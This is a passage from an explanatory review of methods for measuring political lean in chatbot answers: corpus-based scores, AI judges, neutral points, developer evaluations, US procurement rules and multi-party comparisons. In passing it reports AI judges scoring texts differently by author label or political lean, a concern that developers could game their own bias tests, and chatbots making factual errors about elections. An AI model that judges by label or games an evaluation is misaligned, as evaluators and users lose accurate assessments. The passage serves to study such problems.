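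*The Congressional Classification Challenge*, a follow-up study by Yan, Das and colleagues, found that transfer depends on the topic. They sorted the speeches and news articles into 40 topics and trained a separate congressional classifier for each. On the five topics where the classifiers worked best within Congress, including tax, healthcare and climate change, the area under the curve for news articles was 0.82. On the worst five, including abortion and a topic made up largely of procedural phrases, it was 0.64. Researchers can therefore identify the more promising topics from the congressional data alone, before they have any labelled chatbot answers.

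The follow-up also compared House members' speeches with their press releases. A classifier trained on the speeches identified a member's party from their collected press releases almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.99. Within each party, however, members' scores for speeches had almost no relation to their scores for press releases. This supports the earlier point that wording reveals a writer's party far better than the writer's position within it. If most chatbots fall on one side of the scale, their ranking by a phrase count or classifier may mean very little.

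### Other explanations for a lean score

Even if a score works on text by people, a chatbot can score as Democratic or Republican for reasons other than political lean. The best general check, suggested earlier for Rozado's test, is to have equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans answer the same prompts without help from AI, at the same length and in the same format as the chatbot. If their average score matches the chatbot's, the prompts or the task probably explain the chatbot's score. If the scores differ, the chatbot's style could still be the cause, so some explanations need their own checks.

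If the score doesn't measure political lean, it most likely measures topic. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (2017) describes an experiment in which a simple classifier based on topic sorted news articles into left-wing, right-wing and mainstream more accurately than one based on writing style. To find out how much topic contributes, researchers can replace each chatbot answer's score with the average score of human texts on the same topic. If the replacement scores average −0.07 and the original scores average −0.09, topic could account for most of the apparent lean.

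Formal writing can also look partisan if one side's texts in the reference corpus are more formal. Researchers can test a classifier or an embedding for this by scoring answers with no political content, such as instructions for repotting a plant. Any consistent lean in these answers must come from something other than politics. Researchers can also have the language model rewrite its political answers in casual language, check that the position and arguments haven't changed, and score them again.

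Short answers tend to look more extreme. Suppose a model uses Democratic phrases 60% of the time. If each answer contains one partisan phrase, every answer will look wholly partisan. If each contains ten, only about 5% of answers will have nine or more from the same party. The average across all answers is the same in both cases, but counting "strongly partisan" answers would make a model that gives short answers look far more partisan. Researchers can correct for this by cutting answers to the same length or by combining them into batches with equal numbers of partisan phrases.

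An old phrase list can stop working with no obvious sign. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on Salon and Townhall articles from 2006. Its area under the curve was 0.87 for articles from 2007 and fell considerably for later years. Researchers can test an old list on politicians' latest press releases. If the list no longer separates the parties there, they can't infer anything about a chatbot's lean from a score near zero.

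The last common problem is that phrase counts, as described earlier, do not separate quoted phrases from the writer's own. This matters most when a model summarises both sides. One check is to write pairs of short texts, one that uses "death tax" as the writer's own term and one that quotes it as a slogan to criticise it, and compare their scores. Another is to remove every sentence that reports somebody else's view, such as those beginning "Supporters argue", and score the rest. A large change would show that the score depends more on the views the model reports than on statements in its own voice.

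### The lean of AI judges

GPT-4o's correlation of 0.92 is a reason to use AI judges, but they may have a political lean of their own. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites work by Hernandes and Corsi in which GPT-4 showed a slight left-leaning skew compared with people when classifying news sources.

A judge's lean can shift every score by the same amount, like the hypothetical shift in Rozado's outlet scores. This leaves the ranking intact but makes a balanced chatbot look partisan. If the judge scores one side's usual vocabulary as neutral description, it will underrate partisanship on that side only, which can change the ranking. Its scores may also depend on a name or label instead of the text.

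Dutta and colleagues repeated their analysis with four other models as judges, chosen partly for their different reported leans. Scores from Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accounted for 82–84% of the variation in the human ratings, about as much as GPT-4o's, while those from Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1 accounted for about 75%. Compared with GPT-4o's scores, Grok's were more extreme on both sides, Gemini's and DeepSeek's were closer to the center, and Llama's were somewhat further left. The main findings about the stations held with every judge.

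*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports a similar pattern for encyclopedia articles. All four judges found more bias in Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Grok's developer, than in Wikipedia. But they differed widely in how often they rated an article neutral, so agreement on which source is more biased doesn't guarantee agreement on the size of the lean.

Agreement between AI judges doesn't rule out a shared bias. Language models learn from much of the same text, often including Wikipedia, so they may all find Wikipedia's style more neutral than an unfamiliar one. *PoliticsBench* used three judges from different parts of the political range, which agreed closely, at 0.84 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. As a check, the judges also scored three control texts, with positive numbers for the left. The left-leaning text averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3, and the supposedly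 balanced one 15.5. Either the judges shared a lean or the text wasn't quite balanced, and more agreement between AI judges can't show which.

Hiding names tests whether judges react to identities. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat opposing countries in international conflicts, had two judges rescore some pairs of answers with the countries' identities removed, and removing them had only a minor effect. The two judges also ranked the models consistently, and two people who rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores agreed reasonably well with the main judge.

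Labels can matter more when they name the author. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) describes an experiment outside politics in which judges evaluated the same texts under different author labels. Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model. In a later test with a Claude Sonnet judge, only 19% of the label bias was consistent across documents, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't have removed it. It is easier to hide from the judge which chatbot wrote an answer and to delete any sentence in which the chatbot names itself.

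Only human ratings can reveal a bias that all the AI judges share. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three volunteers rated 100 answers from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The average rating from three AI judges correlated with the volunteers' average at 0.626, well below the 0.92 for television. This was a hard test, because the paper deliberately drew the answers from the part of its experiment where the judges agreed least. Even so, the 0.626 is probably a better guide than the television figure to how a judge performs on subtle chatbot answers.

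Human raters can also be biased, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their research assistants might have the same liberal bias as GPT-4o. A more convincing test would use raters from both parties and report each party's ratings separately. If a judge's scores matched one party's ratings much better than the other's, the scores would partly reflect that party's view of politics.

### A validation procedure for a new corpus

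Researchers who build a score from a new reference corpus can test it with the following checks, in order from least effort to most.

1. **Decide what the score is for.** A score that places single answers needs different evidence from one that ranks models or measures the size of a lean. Researchers should write down the claim, and the result that would count against it, before scoring any chatbot.
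2. **Test the score within the corpus.** The test authors should be different from those in the training data, and a version with shuffled party labels shows how much apparent success comes from chance. A score that fails here isn't worth taking further.
3. **Shorten the texts.** Cutting the test speeches to the length of a typical chatbot answer shows how much accuracy is lost through length alone.
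4. **Change the genre.** Press releases or newspaper columns by the same politicians are a good next test, because their party labels are already known. Researchers should report the results by topic and avoid prompts on topics where the score fails. In a country with many parties, they should also check each party separately, since success with the two largest can hide failure with the rest.
5. **Collect human ratings of chatbot answers.** A sample of about 250 answers, spread across topics and models, is enough to tell a weak correlation from a strong one. Researchers should draw it at random within each topic, without looking at the scores. At least three people, from different parties, should rate each answer without knowing which model wrote it. The agreement between raters shows how well any score could reasonably do.
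6. **Rule out the other explanations.** This is the stage for matched human answers and for the checks on topic, style, length, old phrases and quotation. If the method uses an AI judge, researchers should repeat the scoring with judges of different leans and with the models' names hidden.
7. **Score models with a known lean.** Researchers can instruct one model to write as a mild or a strong supporter of each party. The score should put these versions in the right order, including the mild ones, because real chatbots are more likely to resemble those.
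8. **Compare the result with a different kind of evidence.** Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire, and their answers agreed most with politicians on the left. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, the questionnaire results didn't predict their votes. Two of the nine voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. If a text score and a voting test disagree like this, researchers should limit their claim to the kind of output they scored.

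## Choosing the neutral point

A lean score that passes every validation check still needs a neutral point. Take an invented scale on which the average Democrat in Congress scores −100 and the average Republican +100. A chatbot's answers average −20. Whether it leans, and in which direction, depends on the neutral point:

| Neutral point | Value | The chatbot's lean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal distance from the two parties | 0 | 20 points Democratic |
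| Average of all legislators, if Republicans hold 55% of seats | +10 | 30 points Democratic |
| Average of all legislators, if Democrats hold 60% of seats | −20 | None |
| Average citizen's writing | −10 | 10 points Democratic |
| People's answers to the same prompts | −30 | 10 points Republican |
| Score at which readers see no slant | −5 | 15 points Democratic |

### What each neutral point assumes

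Treating the midpoint between two parties as neutral assumes that both are equally far from neutral. The neutral point therefore moves whenever either party does. If the Republicans' language shifted to +140, the midpoint would be +20 and the chatbot's lean would double to 40 points, although its answers hadn't changed.

Setting the neutral point at the average of all legislators assumes that voters define the centre when they choose their representatives. This method counts moderates in proportion to their numbers and works with any number of parties. But the neutral point jumps after an election, and in the table a change of majority is enough to make a clear Democratic lean disappear.

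Setting the neutral point at the average citizen's view treats public opinion as neutral, though the public can be mistaken or unfair to a minority. The average can also be a view that hardly anyone holds. If half the public strongly supports a ban and the other half strongly opposes it, the average is indifference.

Earlier sections recommended using people's answers to the same prompts as a check. If those answers serve as the neutral point, its position depends on whom researchers choose to write them. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans put it at the midpoint between the parties, and a representative sample puts it at the average citizen. People who answer a political question also often argue for their own side, which many users don't want from a chatbot.

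Relying on readers to judge neutrality assumes that they can recognise slant and that their own politics doesn't determine what they see. The main difficulty is that slant may be most effective when readers don't notice it.

### ChatGPT and the average American

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) compared ChatGPT with the American public in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*. They tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is long out of date, but their results show how much the choice of neutral point matters.

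1. They took 19 questions from a 2021 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation.
2. GPT-4 answered the questions 200 times as an "average American".
3. They picked out left-wing and right-wing people among the survey's respondents. Left-wing respondents rated Joe Biden at 70 or more out of 100 and Donald Trump at 15 or less, and right-wing respondents did the reverse.
4. They fitted straight lines relating the average American's answers, GPT-4's version and the real one, to those of each group.

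| | Slope against left-wing Americans | Slope against right-wing Americans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as an average American | 0.752 | 0.056 |
| Real average American | 0.447 | 0.051 |

A slope of 1 would mean that the answers rise and fall by the same amount as the group's answers from one question to the next, and a slope of 0 would mean that they are unrelated. If neutral means equally close to left and right, GPT-4 leans left by 0.696, the difference between its two slopes. But the real public also answered more like the left, with a difference of 0.396. If neutral means the real average American, GPT-4's lean is 0.300, less than half as large.

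Even the 0.300 may be too high. Left-wing Americans' answers explained 54% of the variation in GPT-4's answers and 63% of the variation in the real public's, so the public's answers followed the left's more closely than GPT-4's did. GPT-4 has the steeper slope because its answers varied nearly twice as much from question to question, as one would expect when a model picks much the same option 200 times while the public's average blends people who disagree. With only 19 questions, the gap between the two slopes, 0.752 and 0.447, is about 1.7 standard errors if they are treated as independent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

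The test also measured how GPT-4 portrays an average American, which can differ from how it answers when it is not given a role.

In a second test, GPT-4 wrote short opinion essays on 19 themes, 20 each from a "general", a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. A version of RoBERTa trained to compare the meaning of sentences then scored how similar the general essays were to each side's. The general essays were closer to the left-wing essays on 13 themes and to the right-wing ones on four, including American military supremacy, with two ties. The neutral point was equal similarity to the left-wing and right-wing essays, which GPT-4 had written itself, so the result doesn't show whether the general essays were left of the American public.

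### Asking readers

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) ran the largest study of readers' judgements, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans and collected 180,126 ratings, about 18 per person.

Readers, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), readers rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

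The best part of this evidence is that many Democrats agreed, since a neutral point that only one party accepted would be of little use. But readers may not notice when an answer leaves out an argument they have never heard.

When Westwood and colleagues told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and readers rated them as less slanted. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. A simple instruction can therefore change how readers see an answer, but the result also suggests that answers could be rated as neutral because they take few clear positions. Westwood and colleagues present perceived slant as one criterion among several.

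AI judges are cheaper than human readers but may place the neutral point differently. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and only 2.0% of far-right content.

### Counting arguments for both sides

According to The Decoder, the *Washington Post* test of June 2026 sorted answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both, and treated those that gave both as balanced. The newspaper did not use parties or the public as its standard.

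| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises the conservative principles of its model Arya, yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments far more often than right-leaning ones. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 30 answers per model, in which case the results for Claude and Grok differ by one answer.

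Three categories can't show whether an answer gives the two sides equal space or equally good arguments. An essay with nine paragraphs for gun control and one against could count as balanced. The newspaper's standard also conflicts with using the average citizen as the neutral point. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, but The Decoder notes that most Americans have supported it for decades. An answer that gave both sides equal weight would be balanced by the newspaper's standard but still to the left of the public.

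Some questions may not call for arguments on both sides. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. Including that argument improved its score, but many readers would not think it made the answer better.

### How developers define the goal

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their own models, and neither company places answers on a left–right scale. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, checks every answer for five faults:

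- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The total runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means the judge found none of the faults. Even the example answers that OpenAI prepared to illustrate its standard score above 0. In the worst cases, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models of October 2025 scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones.

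The score has no direction, so a model that was unfair only to conservatives could get the same total as one that was unfair to everybody. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 200 were political, up to 2% of the political responses could show bias.

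Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses equal treatment as its standard and describes a test with 1,350 mirrored pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the answers in each pair were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. It also recorded refusals and whether answers acknowledged opposing views.

Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The comparison slightly favours Claude because it ran with a system prompt containing an instruction to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

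GPT-5, used as a second judge, agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs. In some of the disagreements, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 passed a pair in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex, while Claude marked the pair as uneven. The two judges applied different ideas of neutrality, and the choice between them affected Llama 4's score most.

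Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that in a later run without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Its refusal rate was 2.1%, down from 5.1%. The gain came mainly from humorous stories and requests to persuade the user. Scores this close to 100% leave the test little room to distinguish between good models.

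These tests catch faults that a comparison with a reference corpus misses. A refusal contains no partisan phrases, and a phrase count would not show that one side got three careful paragraphs and the other a list of bullet points. But a corpus comparison shows which side a model's wording resembles, and its standard comes from politicians instead of the company that built the model. Suppose a model writes equally good essays for and against repealing the estate tax but calls it the "death tax" in both. The pair would probably pass Anthropic's test, while a phrase count would find Republican wording. Paired prompts can also miss a lean that appears only when the user takes no side.

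Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests as not transparent enough for outsiders to know how they were developed or whether developers could game them. The criticism fits OpenAI better, because Anthropic published its prompts and its instructions to the judge. Brookings also ran two political quizzes. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test, but Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal", so a shared standard would have to fix the questions as well as the neutral point.

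### When an accurate answer sounds partisan

None of the political neutral points works well when one party is wrong about the facts. Suppose one party claims that a vaccine causes an illness, the other denies it, and the evidence clearly supports the denial. An accurate answer will resemble the second party's speeches, so it will score as leaning toward that party, and only a less accurate answer would score at the midpoint. The Decoder raises this objection to the *Washington Post* test, arguing that right-leaning positions on some of the test's topics conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

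An answer can lean politically even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a higher minimum wage raises pay for 300,000 workers and eliminates 20,000 jobs. One answer says that 300,000 workers got a raise, and another says that the law wiped out 20,000 jobs. Both are accurate, but each gives only the fact that suits one side, and "wiped out" adds a judgement. OpenAI also counts one-sided framing and selective evidence as bias, even when the individual facts are correct.

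In a second reply, Westwood and colleagues don't accept that readers were mistaking facts for partisanship, because the study's topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle, and because people in both parties saw slant. The first reason is stronger. A Democrat may rate an accurate answer about climate change as left-leaning because Democrats often make the same points, so agreement between the parties doesn't rule out that readers made this mistake.

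A partisan-sounding answer is also not necessarily accurate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

Researchers should separate the factual claims in an answer from the rest, because they can check those claims against evidence without a political neutral point. They need a neutral point only for judging the selection of facts, the wording and the value judgements. To test selection, researchers can ask people from both parties to list the most important true facts about each topic before seeing any answers, then count how many of each party's facts a model includes. Some disputes will remain, because the parties also disagree about which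 facts the evidence has settled.

### Neutrality in US government contracts

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", asks that the language models agencies buy be both truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued that December, tells agencies how to carry out the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies operate.

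The OMB memo calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools", as quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). It bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Because the rule depends on the developer's intention, a model could lean strongly without its developer breaking the rule.

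In practice the memo mostly requires paperwork. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, documents describing the model, guidance for users and a way to give feedback. They may also ask about training and evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the memo doesn't ban any particular model. The law firm adds that agencies should be able to end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach, that the memo covers existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and that it expires on 11 December 2027.

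Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, drafted a standard AI clause. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected in August to parts of a revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles".

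The agency issued the clause on 1 October without waiting for formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Four days later, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon had sent its purchasing officials guidance on the same two principles.

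Measurement is still the weak point of the administration's effort. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall, who worked on the study of readers, objects that the effort offers no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A vendor that can pick its own test can also pick the neutral point, and the table at the start of this section shows how much that choice affects the measured lean.

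### More than two parties

In a multi-party country, a midpoint between two parties depends on which two researchers choose. The problem is worse when parties differ on more than one dimension. Here is an invented parliament, with economic policy running from 0 (left) to 10 (right) and social issues from 0 (libertarian) to 10 (traditional), as in the expert survey that Chen and colleagues used to interpret votes:

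| Party | Seats | Economic policy | Social issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 30% | 2 | 3 |
| Liberals | 15% | 5 | 2 |
| Conservatives | 30% | 8 | 6 |
| Nationalists | 25% | 4 | 9 |

A chatbot scores 4 on economic policy and 5 on social issues. The midpoint between Labour and the Conservatives is 5 and 4.5, so the chatbot looks left-wing on the economy and slightly traditional on social issues. The midpoint between Labour and the Nationalists is 3 and 6, so the same chatbot looks right-wing on the economy and libertarian on social issues when measured from that point.

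On a map with two dimensions, researchers can usually find a point equally far from three parties, but a fourth will rarely be at the same distance, so requiring equal distance from every party doesn't help. They can instead use an average weighted by seats, which is at 4.75 and 5.25 here, but it shifts with every election and may lie where no party stands. Sakhawat and colleagues also conclude that a single left–right axis is not enough to describe a model's politics.

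A report is more informative if it gives a model's distance from each party separately, as the Swedish election study did, and states which neutral point it uses to call a model "moderate" or "centrist". Equal treatment works better than a midpoint as a standard in multiparty systems. Researchers can write the same request on behalf of every party and compare the quality of the answers, which for eight parties means 28 pairs per request. This would show which parties' supporters get worse help, even in a country where people disagree about where the centre is.
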